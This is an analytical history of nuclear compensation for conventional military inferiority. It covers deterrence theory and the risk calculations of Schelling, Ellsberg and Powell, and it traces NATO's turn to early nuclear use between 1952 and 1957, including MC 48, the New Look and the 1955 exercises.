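# Nuclear weapons as compensation for military inferiority, from NATO in the 1950s to the AI race

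## How a nuclear threat can make up for weaker forces

Nuclear compensation means relying on nuclear threats to make up for weaker non-nuclear forces or technology. A state that expects to lose a non-nuclear war warns its opponent that it may use nuclear weapons first. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) adopted this policy in the 1950s because its member governments thought they could not match the Soviet army. Russia did the same after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Pakistan has done so against India since the 2000s. China, also weaker than its rival, instead promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The question now is whether a state that falls behind a rival in artificial intelligence (AI) can offset the gap with its nuclear arsenal.

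### Terms and tasks

Conventional forces are all armed forces and weapons that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. Strategic nuclear weapons threaten the opponent's homeland from afar. Non-strategic nuclear weapons, which many writers call tactical, are meant for use on the battlefield or in the surrounding region, and may be as small as an artillery shell.

First use means using nuclear weapons before the opponent does, and a no-first-use pledge rules it out. Nuclear weapons can compensate for weaker conventional forces only if the state threatens first use, because weapons reserved for responding to a nuclear attack do not help against a conventional one. The nuclear threshold is the point in a conflict at which a state would use nuclear weapons, so a state with a low threshold would use them early. Escalation is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, intended or not. A state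 has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

Deterrence uses a threat to keep an opponent from starting something, while compellence uses one to make it stop or reverse something. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the difference with two cars in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960 (Schelling, 1980). A driver who parks across a road deters, because the other driver must decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to threaten to ram it, and must then decide whether to do so. Either kind of threat can work by denial, when the opponent expects to fail, or by punishment, when it expects to suffer more than success is worth.

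Nuclear weapons can help the weaker side in three ways. The threat of using them can deter an attack. If the attack comes anyway, they can persuade the attacker to halt, perhaps through limited nuclear use, which means using one or a few weapons while holding the rest back. They can also destroy the attacking troops, which is a direct form of denial.

Some of these jobs are harder than others. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a deterrent threat has no time limit, and recommend threats for deterrence but promises for compellence. Halting an attack is compellence, and it is harder than deterrence because the attacker has already spent lives and prestige on the attack. Destroying an army takes many weapons near the front, and some may explode on the land that the defender wants to save.

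### Why an opponent might not believe it

All three jobs are harder if the attacker has a second-strike capability, because a defender that uses nuclear weapons then invites its own destruction, and the attacker knows it. In a 1959 lecture, the American strategist Daniel Ellsberg called this a built-in implausibility of threats, since carrying them out would also harm the threatener. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four remedies. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

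The difficulty grew with the Soviet arsenal. *Strategic Nuclear Parity and NATO Defense Doctrine* (Burrell, 1978) recounts how the American threat of all-out retaliation, which depended on American invulnerability, lost its credibility once the Soviet Union could strike the United States in return. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) asks more generally why the two arsenals do not cancel out, given that each side can make any war do the other more harm than good. If they did, the bigger army would decide the matter and nuclear compensation would be impossible.

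One answer is to threaten a smaller nuclear strike. A government that would not destroy an enemy's cities over a border province might still fire a single weapon at a column of troops. This is less suicidal because the enemy still has its cities to lose, which gives it a reason to hold back. But the enemy may answer in kind, or accept the loss and keep advancing. The defender then faces its original choice again, with a nuclear war already under way.

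Schelling's answer removes the need for a deliberate decision to start an all-out war. The threatening government instead takes steps that leave neither side sure of avoiding one, which Schelling called the "threat that leaves something to chance". The danger comes from false alarms, misread intentions and imperfect control over one's own forces, and any limited war between nuclear powers already carries some of it. Schelling compared Western troops in Europe to a series of trip wires, each with its own chance of setting off general war, with the odds rising as the enemy moves from one to the next. This kind of threat also helps if deterrence fails, because a government that threatened certain war must then fight it or lose face, while one that threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding it.

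The danger has to be real, though. Schelling said that a government cannot just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to drown everyone in a rowing boat unless the others row, but one who starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive. For compellence, which means forcing an opponent to act, the risk must also be small, because it continues until the opponent complies. A 1% chance of disaster each week adds up to nearly 10% over ten weeks. At 50% a week, both sides would have an even chance of perishing before the opponent had begun to withdraw.

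Schelling argues that limited nuclear use is itself a threat of this kind. A single explosion does direct damage, but it also raises the probability of total war, because nobody quite knows what follows once one country has exploded a nuclear weapon on another's territory. A government planning such a strike therefore cannot count on controlling the consequences, and this lack of control gives the threat part of its force.

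It is much less certain that leaders can keep such a risk at the level they choose. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) write in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'* that the risk must be high enough to deter the opponent and low enough for the threatener to bear. They modelled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States confronted the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba, and concluded that both sides lost control over the risk. In their model the probability of nuclear war reached as much as 60%. They chose the model's parameters from historical narratives, so the figure is not a measurement. Even a fraction of it would be more than most governments would knowingly accept unless their survival was at stake.

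### The stability-instability paradox

Secure second-strike forces on both sides should make nuclear war less likely, but they may make conventional war more likely, because states that feel safe from nuclear war feel freer to fight other wars. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Most writers credit the political scientist Glenn Snyder with the idea, but Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, finds a clear statement of it from 1956 by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart. Snyder was less sure of the idea than his reputation suggests. In his 1965 essay, quoted on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), he added "but one could argue precisely the opposite."

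The paradox hurts the conventionally weaker state, because a stable nuclear balance restores the advantage of the larger army. The weaker state therefore has a motive to keep the balance a little unstable, for instance by stationing nuclear weapons near the front or being vague about when it would use them, so that its opponent can never treat a conventional war as safe. Doing so also raises the chance of a nuclear war that nobody wants.

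The opponent can also adjust its attack. In a later model by Powell, *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), the challenger faces a trade-off between military power and nuclear risk. It uses less power the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side. A nuclear threat may therefore reduce the scale of an attack without preventing it. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, extends the paradox to the conflicts of 2025 in which one belligerent had no nuclear weapons, as in Ukraine. Park argues that the arsenals of the belligerents' patrons limited how far such a war could escalate but still allowed brutal and sustained conventional fighting.

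### How much risk is enough

A small calculation shows what a threat has to achieve. Suppose that an attacker gains G if its attack succeeds without nuclear use, and loses N if nuclear weapons are used, which happens with probability p. If it stays at home it gains and loses nothing. On average the attack is then worth

(1 − p) × G − p × N

and this is negative whenever p is greater than G/(G + N).

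With G = 10 and N = 990, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%, so even an attacker who thinks the threat is almost certainly empty has good reason not to attack. With G = 990 and the same N, the threshold is 50%. This attacker wants its prize as much as it fears a nuclear strike, perhaps because its leaders think their own survival depends on winning, so a small risk of a strike will not deter it.

The fraction G/(G + N) is a special case of what Powell calls resolve, the largest risk of a nuclear strike that a state will run to prevail. Powell's formula is (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the value of prevailing, s the cost of giving in and d the cost of nuclear disaster. An attacker that loses nothing by calling off its attack has s = 0, so the formula becomes w/(w + d), which is the same fraction with w as G and d as N.

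The main weakness of the example is that it treats p as a fixed number. In a real crisis the defender has to create the risk and share it, and the same formula gives the most risk it will accept. Suppose the defender only wants to keep what it has, so w = 0, and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the disputed territory is worth 500 to it, it will accept a risk of up to 50%. If the territory is worth 5, it will accept at most 0.5%, which is half of what it takes to deter even the attacker with little to gain. The attacker can make the same estimate, so p falls when the defender's stake is small, however many warheads the defender owns. Powell concludes that small nuclear states can generally deter the United States from trying to overthrow their regimes, but that the outcome is much less certain when it is unclear which side cares more.

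A state's resolve also sets only an upper limit on the risk it runs. Powell describes a nuclear crisis as an auction in which both sides bid with risk. The higher bidder wins, but both run the risk at which the lower bidder drops out. In one of Powell's illustrations, a state willing to run a 10% risk runs about 1.5%. If both sides know who would go further, the less determined side gives way at once and there is no crisis. The danger arises when each side thinks it is the more determined.

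The calculation also assumes that the attack succeeds unless nuclear weapons stop it. If conventional defences instead give the attack only an even chance, and the attacker loses nothing if it fails, the expected gain halves and the risk needed in the harder case drops from 50% to 33%. Better conventional forces therefore reduce the nuclear risk a state has to create.

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) presents a model in which nuclear risk does not always make up for a smaller army. To deter an attack, the defender must be willing to fight, and the attacker must expect that fighting will not be worthwhile. Nuclear risk discourages the attacker, but it also makes war worse for the defender. When both sides care a great deal about the prize, as with West Germany in the Cold War, deterrence usually depends on the attacker's calculation, so nuclear risk lets the defender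 keep a smaller army. When both care little, the defender's own reluctance tends to be the obstacle, so more nuclear risk means that it needs a larger army to deter. The model therefore suggests that nuclear threats are least likely to replace troops in minor disputes, where a cheap substitute would be most welcome.

Finally, the attacker in the example can only attack or stay at home, but a real attacker may try to destroy the defender's nuclear weapons first. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) defines a "critical risk" for this decision, which is how likely a state must think an enemy strike is before it would rather strike first than wait. If peace is worth 100 and being struck first is worth 0, a state for which striking first is worth 20 will wait until it is 80% sure that an attack is coming. If the opponent's arsenal is so vulnerable that striking first is worth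 90, the state will strike once it sees a 10% chance of attack. A weaker state that threatens early nuclear use while its own weapons are vulnerable therefore gives its opponent both a reason to expect an attack and an opportunity to strike first.

### Two explanations of nuclear reliance

The common explanation for why some states rely on nuclear threats more than others is that their conventional forces are weaker. The boldest version comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whom The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes as writing that "small conventional forces are equivalent to large conventional forces" because nobody can use large forces against a nuclear power. Schram's model contradicts this for disputes that don't threaten a state's survival. The usual, more modest version predicts that weaker states will threaten first use more often than stronger ones and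 build weapons for limited use, and that they will keep doing both for as long as they remain weaker. If nuclear weapons are a better value than conventional forces, a weaker state has little reason to spend heavily on catching up.

Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, a scholar of Russian strategy, accepts that conventional inferiority can make a state rely on nuclear weapons, but denies that this reliance is permanent. Governments that doubt they could control escalation after using a nuclear weapon will look for conventional ways to fight a regional war, and should rely less on nuclear threats as they acquire them. Bruusgaard developed this claim from Russia's record since 2000. If she is right, states should make more nuclear threats and more plans for limited nuclear use when they see themselves as conventionally vulnerable, and fewer as their conventional forces improve.

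The two explanations lead to the same prediction for a weak state that stays weak, but to different ones for a state that improves its forces while remaining inferior. If inferiority alone drives reliance on nuclear weapons, the state's doctrine should change little until it has caught up. If Bruusgaard is right, its threshold for nuclear use should rise well before then, at least for the smaller wars that the new forces can handle, and should fall again if it loses those forces. Governments have reasons to exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, so the weapons a state builds and the exercises it holds matter as well as its doctrine. A weaker state that has never threatened first use, such as China, is a problem mainly for the common explanation.

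### Five questions for each case

Ellsberg said of his own framework that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions", and that is also a fair description of the arithmetic above. No single mechanism covers every confrontation. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) uses four models to account for crises that include Cuba in 1962 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan. Asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

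1. What was at stake? The attacker's possible gain sets the risk needed to deter it, and the defender's possible loss sets the risk that it can credibly run.
2. What event would trigger nuclear use? A precise trigger tells the opponent how far it can safely go. A vague one may deter more, but it invites probing and mistakes.
3. Was limited use believable? The state needed suitable weapons and some reason to expect that its opponent would stop instead of replying.
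4. Could the arsenal survive an attack? If not, the threat may have given the opponent a reason to strike first.
5. What cheaper alternatives existed? More troops, better conventional weapons, an ally or a smaller political aim might have brought the same security with less danger.

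## NATO turns to nuclear weapons, 1952 to 1957

### The gap in divisions

NATO's planners measured the Soviet threat mainly by counting divisions, army formations of 10,000 to 25,000 soldiers. In a secret study, NATO (1951) estimated that the Soviet army could grow to 320 divisions within 30 days of mobilising, and could build up to between 75 and 120 of them in a campaign against Western Europe. NATO had about 35 divisions at the time, in varying states of readiness, according to *NATO the first five years 1949-1954* by Ismay, the alliance's first secretary general. In 1954 Ismay counted 175 Soviet divisions and about 80 more from the Soviet Union's East European allies, a force that could grow to 400 after a month's mobilisation. Twenty-two of the Soviet divisions, most of them armoured, were in East Germany, with 60 more behind them.

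American analysts later found the count misleading, and some officials suspected this in the 1950s. According to notes published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the French representative Parodi asked how a country that had suffered so much destruction could support such an army, and whether its divisions were comparable to Western ones. Ismay also warned against judging armies by numbers alone. But NATO set its own targets in divisions, so the Soviet total influenced how large a force its members thought they needed.

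The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments meet, tried to close the gap at Lisbon in February 1952. According to Duffield's *Lisbon Agreement on NATO Force Levels*, it wanted 42 divisions ready to fight by the end of 1954 and another 48 in reserve that could mobilise within 30 days. Pedlow's *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969* gives a total of 96 divisions and allows 90 days for mobilisation. At the end of 1952 the members had the 25 ready divisions they had promised and 20 of the roughly 29 reserve divisions. Progress then slowed, and in April 1953 the Council cut its goal for the end of that year from about 72 divisions to about 57.

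The main obstacle to meeting the Lisbon goals was money. Duffield writes that the goals rested on overoptimistic economic assumptions, and Ismay reports that two member states trained no reserves in 1953 because they could not afford to. The allies also thought a Soviet attack less imminent than the United States did, according to the US National Security Council (1953), which noted that many of them doubted they could meet the defence targets "without intolerable political and economic strains". NATO's members had more people and far more industry than the Soviet bloc, so they could have raised larger armies, but they preferred to spend the money on other things.

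The first draft of NATO's strategy, in October 1949, already called for prompt delivery of the atomic bomb. After Denmark objected to the explicit wording, the defence ministers changed it to strategic bombing "with all types of weapons, without exception", and agreed that the strategy remained the same. Until 1953, however, NATO expected the bombing to accompany a large conventional build-up. Its strategic guidance of December 1952 still allowed "no relaxation" in the planned expansion of the armies.

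### Eisenhower's New Look

Dwight Eisenhower, who had been NATO's first supreme commander in Europe, became US president in January 1953 after promising both security and lower spending. The federal government was running a deficit of more than $9 billion a year. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, the budget director, Joseph Dodge, proposed cuts in March that would have limited military spending to $34.6 billion in the 1955 fiscal year, against a forecast of $44 billion. The Army replied that it would have to shrink from 20 divisions to 12. The Air Force, which had 98 wings (its main combat units) and had hoped for 143, would be limited to 79. The chiefs warned of "a grave threat to the survival of our allies", and the administration dropped its goal of balancing the budget by 1955.

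Dodge's plan removed forces without replacing them. During a financial crisis in 1952, Britain's military chiefs had already proposed relying more on atomic weapons so that they could cut conventional forces, but they failed to persuade their American colleagues. Eisenhower's administration came to the same conclusion in its own review, which the press called the New Look.

The result was NSC 162/2, a secret policy statement that Eisenhower approved on 30 October 1953. The National Security Council argued that heavy government spending led to inflation or "repressive taxation", and that either would weaken the economy on which long-term defence depended. It therefore concluded that the United States should deter the Soviet Union "at the lowest feasible cost". The council also judged that Western Europe could not stop a full-scale Soviet attack, even with the German troops then planned, and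 that the main deterrent was American readiness to retaliate with atomic weapons. But it warned that any major withdrawal of American troops from Europe would look like a loss of interest and seriously weaken the alliance.

The best-known sentence of NSC 162/2 directed that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". The State and Defense Departments soon disagreed about what it meant. Smith (1953) told Eisenhower in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* that the State Department took it mainly as permission for the armed forces to plan on having the weapons. In its view, the president would still decide case by case whether to use them, because using them in a small war might widen it or drive away allies. In March 1955 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason why nuclear weapons should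 not be used on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

The council also foresaw that the policy would weaken once both sides had plenty of atomic weapons, because each could then inflict critical damage on the other and neither could prevent retaliation. It wrote that the threat of general war would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression". The administration knew of this problem when it adopted the policy, and Schelling and Ellsberg later analysed it as a problem of credibility.

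Secretary of State John Foster Dulles presented the New Look to the public in a speech in New York on 12 January 1954. Dulles (1954), in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, argued that an enemy who could choose the place and method of fighting would force the United States to prepare for everything, from the Arctic to the tropics. If the United States relied on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing", it could select a few kinds of force and get "more basic security at less cost". Dulles compared this to a town where people lock their doors but rely on the police to deter burglars, instead of posting a guard in every house. He never mentioned nuclear weapons directly, but his phrase "massive retaliatory power" gave the policy its popular name, massive retaliation.

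The speech caused considerable confusion. According to Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), by March Eisenhower had said the doctrine was not new, while Dulles maintained that it was, though in a more modest form.

### Retaliation and battlefield use

Massive retaliation was the threat that, if Soviet forces attacked, long-range bombers under American or British national command would destroy bases, industry and centres of government in the Soviet homeland. This is deterrence by punishment, and in principle it needs few soldiers in Europe.

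Using nuclear weapons on the battlefield is mainly a strategy of denial. Artillery, short-range rockets and fighter-bombers would hit the invading army before it could overrun Western Europe. The defender still needs an army to find the enemy's troops, slow them down and hold the ground.

In April 1954 Dulles pointed to the disparity in conventional forces and told the Council that NATO should "use atomic weapons as conventional weapons against the military assets of the enemy". NATO expected to strike the Soviet Union and the Soviet army at the same time, from the first hours of a war. Pedlow therefore argues that the term massive retaliation fits the plan of 1954 better than the plan of 1957, to which historians usually apply it. Neither plan included an option to use one or two weapons against a major invasion and then wait for the Soviet reply.

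### MC 48, step by step

In July 1953 General Matthew Ridgway, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, reported the findings of the alliance's first thorough study of nuclear war. Governments did not welcome its conclusion that using nuclear weapons would require more troops, because casualties would be so high. Ridgway's successor, General Alfred Gruenther, set up a "New Approach Group" in August to look at the question again, and its work led to a paper called MC 48. The Military Committee, made up of the members' chiefs of staff, approved the paper in November 1954, and the Council approved it on 17 December.

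The committee reasoned that NATO would not start a war, so one could come only through Soviet aggression or miscalculation (NATO, 1954). The Soviet Union might invade with conventional forces alone and hope that NATO would hold back its nuclear weapons. The committee thought this a "remote possibility", because NATO could stop such an invasion only by using nuclear weapons at once. It argued that Soviet leaders "must realize this" and would therefore begin with a surprise nuclear attack on the forces that could retaliate.

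This argument made NATO's first use look like little more than a reply to a Soviet nuclear attack. But the committee expected the Soviet attack largely because of NATO's own plan. Soviet leaders who believed NATO would use nuclear weapons immediately had good reason to destroy those weapons first, which is the danger Ellsberg's "critical risk" describes. If they did not believe it, a conventional invasion was more likely than the committee supposed. MC 48 thus depended on a threat credible enough to deter an invasion but that would not provoke a surprise attack.

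The committee expected the war to begin with a phase of about 30 days or less, in which each side would deliver most of its nuclear weapons as fast as it could to destroy the other's means of delivery. Most of the destruction would come in the first days or weeks. The committee expected NATO's larger stockpile to give the alliance a major advantage, perhaps enough to make the Soviet Union capitulate. If the Soviet Union did not capitulate, a second phase of uncertain length would follow, which the committee had not yet studied in detail.

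NATO needed to use its atomic weapons quickly because it would have only minutes' warning of a surprise air attack, and its air defences could not stop a determined one. The only practical way to protect European cities and bases was to destroy Soviet aircraft on their own airfields, before they took off or before they could return for another load. The committee wrote of NATO's atomic weapons, "Any delay in their use - even measured in hours - could be fatal".

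The committee expected Soviet ground forces to outnumber NATO's by at least two to one. It thought NATO would still need its armies, even with nuclear weapons. To break through a strong defensive line, an attacker has to concentrate troops at one point, where a nuclear weapon can destroy them. If the attacker spreads out to avoid this, the attack loses force and an ordinary defence has a better chance of stopping it. Both effects depend on a line strong enough to make the attacker concentrate. The committee therefore wanted troops who were ready to fight on the first day and trained to use nuclear weapons alongside ordinary ones. It gave lower priority to forces that would arrive later, since the first phase would probably settle the war.

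The new strategy was supposed to make up for missing soldiers, but it also needed a West German army, which did not exist in 1954. NATO then planned to give up most of West Germany and defend a line along the Rhine and IJssel rivers, which left the industrial Ruhr exposed. The committee said that battlefield nuclear weapons alone could not hold even that line. With German divisions as well, NATO could for the first time fight much farther east.

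### Authority in advance

In MC 48, the Military Committee asked governments to let its commanders "plan and make preparations on the assumption" that NATO would use nuclear weapons from the outset of a war. The Council agreed, but its ministers added that they had not handed over "the responsibility of governments to make decisions" about carrying out the plans if war came.

This kept planning formally separate from the decision to fight, but the separation was hard to maintain in practice. A commander who has trained and positioned an army for nuclear war may have no good conventional plan to fall back on, and ministers would have had only hours to overrule the preparations. The committee worried that NATO's democracies would lose time because they had to decide as a group, and it listed the Soviet Union's ability to decide at once among Soviet military advantages.

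Under NSC 162/2, American officials were to obtain allies' advance consent for nuclear attacks launched from American bases on their territory, wherever that consent was necessary. Permission to fire American weapons remained with the president, who could also give it in advance. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (Wellerstein 2020) reproduces the American rule from 1956, under which the president would determine "such authorization as may be given in advance". In May 1957 Eisenhower approved such an authorisation for emergencies in which commanders had no time to obtain a decision from him.

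Authorizing officers in advance to use nuclear weapons makes the threat of retaliation more believable, because an attacker cannot escape it by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines. It also increases the chance that an officer will start a nuclear war by mistake. NATO had a strong reason to accept this risk because its strategy treated a delay of a few hours as fatal.

### The strategy of 1957

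Britain wanted to go further, and in 1956 it pressed the Council to rely almost entirely on nuclear weapons so that members could reduce their armies. Other governments refused. In a directive issued that December, the Council told commanders to count on nuclear weapons from the start of a major attack, but it also required enough conventional strength to deal with small incursions. Pedlow points out that the Council thereby rejected a "trip-wire" strategy, in which NATO's troops would serve only to trigger nuclear retaliation.

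Two papers put the directive into effect in May 1957. The main one, MC 14/2, *Overall Strategic Concept for the Defense of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1957), was more explicit about first use than MC 48. The Military Committee now accepted that a general war might grow out of a miscalculation or a limited clash, and that Soviet forces might not use nuclear weapons at first in such a war. NATO would use them "whether or not the Soviets employ nuclear weapons", and had to be ready to "take the initiative".

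The committee said NATO should be able to deal with smaller attacks (infiltration, incursions and hostile local actions) "without necessarily having recourse to nuclear weapons". But if Soviet forces took part and tried to widen or prolong the fighting, NATO would use every weapon it had, because it had no "concept of limited war with the Soviets". The Dutch representative found this statement too categorical and gave his approval only after reserving the right to ask for a revision.

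The Dutch objected that NATO's papers did not specify how many days or kilometres of fighting would turn a local incident into a general war. The Soviet Union might therefore seize a small piece of territory and stop, leaving NATO to decide whether to fight a nuclear war to get it back. NATO had prepared for a border incident and for an all-out attack, but had made few preparations for anything in between.

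The companion paper, MC 48/2, *Measures to Implement the Strategic Concept* (1957), divided NATO's forces into nuclear retaliatory forces, mostly long-range bombers under national command, and "shield" forces, which would defend territory with their own nuclear weapons. Retaliatory and early-warning units had to be constantly ready. All forces had to disperse to survive, and aircraft had to be able to move to other bases at short notice. The committee also asked for arrangements to delegate authority, such as "automatic delegation of authority when communications are disrupted".

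### Weapons and formations

The first nuclear weapon for the US Army's own use was the 280 mm atomic cannon, which weighed more than 80 tons and could fire a shell about 30 kilometres. The Army fired a live nuclear shell from it only once, in the Nevada desert in May 1953, with an explosive force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. The guns reached West Germany that autumn. In January 1954 Gruenther, quoted by Ismay, described the guns and short-range aircraft as part of "a very effective shield". He argued that an enemy would have to mass its troops to break through, which would make them extremely vulnerable to atomic attack. NATO had already held its first air and ground exercise with simulated atomic weapons in September 1953, when American, Belgian and French troops took part in Exercise Monte Carlo near the Rhine.

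Rockets soon proved more practical than the cannon, which was too heavy for many roads and bridges. The Honest John, an unguided rocket launched from a truck, arrived in Europe in the mid-1950s and had a range of about 25 kilometres. The Corporal, a guided missile, could hit targets about 130 kilometres away but took hours to prepare.

From 1956 the Army also reorganized its infantry divisions, replacing the three regiments in each with five smaller "battle groups" that could fight on their own. It called the new formation the pentomic division. The groups were to stay far enough apart that one nuclear explosion could not destroy more than one of them, then come together quickly to attack. An infantry division shrank from about 17,000 soldiers to fewer than 14,000. Commanders found five scattered groups hard to control, and the smaller division was weaker in a long conventional fight. The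 Army began to abandon the design in 1961.

That year it also sent the Davy Crockett to Europe. This light launcher, which a jeep or a few soldiers could carry, fired a nuclear warhead two to four kilometres. The explosion was equivalent to only about 20 tons of TNT, but the radiation could kill troops hundreds of metres away. The weapon took the 1950s reliance on nuclear weapons to its extreme, since a small infantry team could now start a nuclear war. It was also so close to the front that its crew might have to fire it or lose it within minutes of an attack.

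According to a declassified Pentagon history, American nuclear weapons arrived in Britain in 1954, West Germany in 1955, Italy in 1957, France in 1958, Turkey in 1959, and Greece and the Netherlands in 1960. By the second half of the 1960s, about 7,000 were in Europe. The total American stockpile grew from 1,169 warheads in 1953 to 18,638 in 1960.

### Did it save money?

The table compares spending, troops and warheads, using official US figures. Spending is for fiscal years, which then ended on 30 June, and includes items outside the Defense Department's budget, such as warhead production. Troop numbers are for the end of each fiscal year.

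| | 1953 | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National defence spending ($ billion) | 52.8 | 49.3 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| Active-duty troops (millions) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| Of these, in the Army (millions) | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Nuclear warheads in the US stockpile | 1,169 | 1,703 | 2,422 | 3,692 | 5,543 |

Between 1953 and 1957, US military spending fell by 14% and the number of troops by 21%. The Army lost more than a third of its soldiers, while the nuclear stockpile nearly quintupled. At first sight, this is what the New Look was meant to achieve.

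But the Korean War ended in July 1953, so spending would have fallen under any policy. The figures do not separate the effect of peace from the effect of relying on nuclear weapons. In 1957 the United States still spent more than three times as much on defence as it had in 1950, before the war, and kept nearly twice as many people in uniform.

It is fairer to compare the outcome with the plans that Eisenhower inherited, and by that measure the United States did save money. President Truman's last budget would have raised the armed forces to 3.65 million people by mid-1954, but they fell to 3.3 million. The Defense Department spent about $35.5 billion in the 1955 fiscal year, close to the limit that the chiefs had called a grave threat two years earlier. The United States made these savings while keeping five divisions in West Germany throughout.

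The savings for the European members are harder to measure. They avoided the cost of meeting the Lisbon goals. Time's *NATO Atomic Strategy* reported that planners had come to believe the smaller land force, with German divisions added, was enough to slow a surprise attack and matched "what the NATO allies feel able to spend". But the nuclear strategy also required new spending on radar, air defence, spare airfields and troops on constant alert. The Military Committee asked governments to approve MC 48 before anyone had worked out what it would cost. A year later Ismay told the Council that the strategy would need "considerable expenditure", and that governments were finding it hard to explain to voters why.

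In February 1957 Britain told the Council that it would reduce its forces on the Continent, citing financial difficulties, according to *North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (2009). In April it announced that it would end conscription. Britain had come to treat nuclear weapons as a reason to cut troops that MC 48 still required.

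## Why NATO moved away from early nuclear use

### Two exercises in 1955

NATO first rehearsed its new strategy on a large scale in June 1955, six months after its governments approved MC 48. Exercise Carte Blanche was mainly an air war over West Germany and its western neighbours. Rawnsley describes it in *A 1955 War Game Was NATO’s First Glimpse Into the Nuclear Abyss*. Belgian, British and Dutch forces played Northland, the Soviet attacker, while American, Canadian and French forces played Southland, the NATO defender. Northland had slightly more aircraft. Each side attacked the other's air bases with imaginary atomic bombs, and umpires told people at the bases when a bomb had hit, how far away it had landed and what damage it had done. Aircrews flew 12,347 sorties, according to the German armed forces' short history *Air Defender 23 and its predecessors*.

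The two sides used 335 bombs in about a week, each roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They aimed at airfields and troops, not cities, but 268 of the bombs fell on German soil. The exercise staff estimated that 1.7 million Germans would have died and another 3.5 million would have been wounded. NCAP, a British archive of aerial photographs, instead puts civilian casualties at 4.5 million, and *The Airborne Mafia*, a history of the US Army's paratroop generals, gives two million dead before any deaths from radiation.

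Air Commodore Peter Wykeham-Barnes, chief of staff of the allied air forces, told reporters that battlefield nuclear war favoured the aggressor and that an all-out atomic war would have "no winners and no losers". An advantage for the aggressor would give both sides a reason to strike first, which was awkward for a defensive alliance.

Most German military commentators concluded that their country would have ceased to exist (*Reluctant German Soldiers*, The Spectator). Some Germans now saw merit in the ideas of Colonel von Bonin, whom the West German government had dismissed that March. Bonin wanted an elite force of 150,000 instead of the 500,000 soldiers NATO had asked for. In the British parliament, a former war minister, Frederick Bellenger, said the exercise showed the need for "almost revolutionary changes" in tactics (Hansard 1955). The effect on the wider public is less clear. Rawnsley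 reports that polls showed growing opposition to nuclear weapons, but *Kampf dem Atomtod*, a German account of the movement against them, finds that the exercise drew surprisingly little response. NATO kept its strategy and confirmed it two years later in MC 14/2.

The US Army held its own test, Exercise Sage Brush, in Louisiana from 31 October to 15 December 1955, with about 110,000 soldiers and 40,000 air force personnel. It wanted to know whether scattered units could keep moving and stay in touch with their commanders in an atomic war, and it concluded that mobility was vital. But the umpires did not count fallout casualties, so the players used simulated atomic weapons indiscriminately, which makes the exercise a poor guide to what troops could have survived.

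The plan to fight a nuclear war with scattered units was weakest in command and supply. General James Gavin, one of the Army's main thinkers on atomic tactics, realised that each battalion would need as much communications equipment as he had used to command a division in the Second World War. Scattered units also had to be supplied from the air, and any airfield or depot large enough to do this was an obvious nuclear target. *The Airborne Mafia* concludes that the Army had not solved this problem when it abandoned the pentomic division.

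### When both sides have nuclear weapons

MC 48 had counted on the West's lead in nuclear weapons. The lead in numbers lasted into the 1960s, but it became less useful. In the late 1950s the Soviet army received short-range nuclear rockets, which could hit NATO's troops, depots and airfields. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile with the range to reach the United States, and in October it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. An American president who used nuclear weapons to save Europe would soon be risking American cities as well.

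American war games had already shown how much a two-sided nuclear battle differed from a one-sided one. Reinhardt (1964), at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, looked back on these games in *Nuclear Weapons and Limited Warfare*. As an Army colonel in the early 1950s, he had been enthusiastic about atomic weapons, arguing that they would make the frontal assault the cheapest form of attack. But in the games, even when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its commander might wait days for permission to use them. By then the enemy had sometimes beaten the local army or reached friendly towns where the Americans could not fire.

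In war games where both sides had nuclear weapons, a limited war was likely to end in a destructive stalemate, and the country the United States was trying to save probably suffered more than the aggressor. The players joked that it was "much easier to annihilate our friends than our enemies". Most of these games were set in the Middle East and Asia, whereas Central Europe was more crowded and mattered more to the Soviet Union.

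A special group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) studied the same question for Europe. Officials had asked for a stronger case for small battlefield nuclear weapons, so the group had no obvious motive to understate their value. Its scenario was a large Soviet conventional attack in 1967 that NATO could not contain, followed by NATO's use of nuclear weapons and a Soviet reply. The group assumed that neither side would attack the American or Soviet homeland and that both would try to limit harm to civilians.

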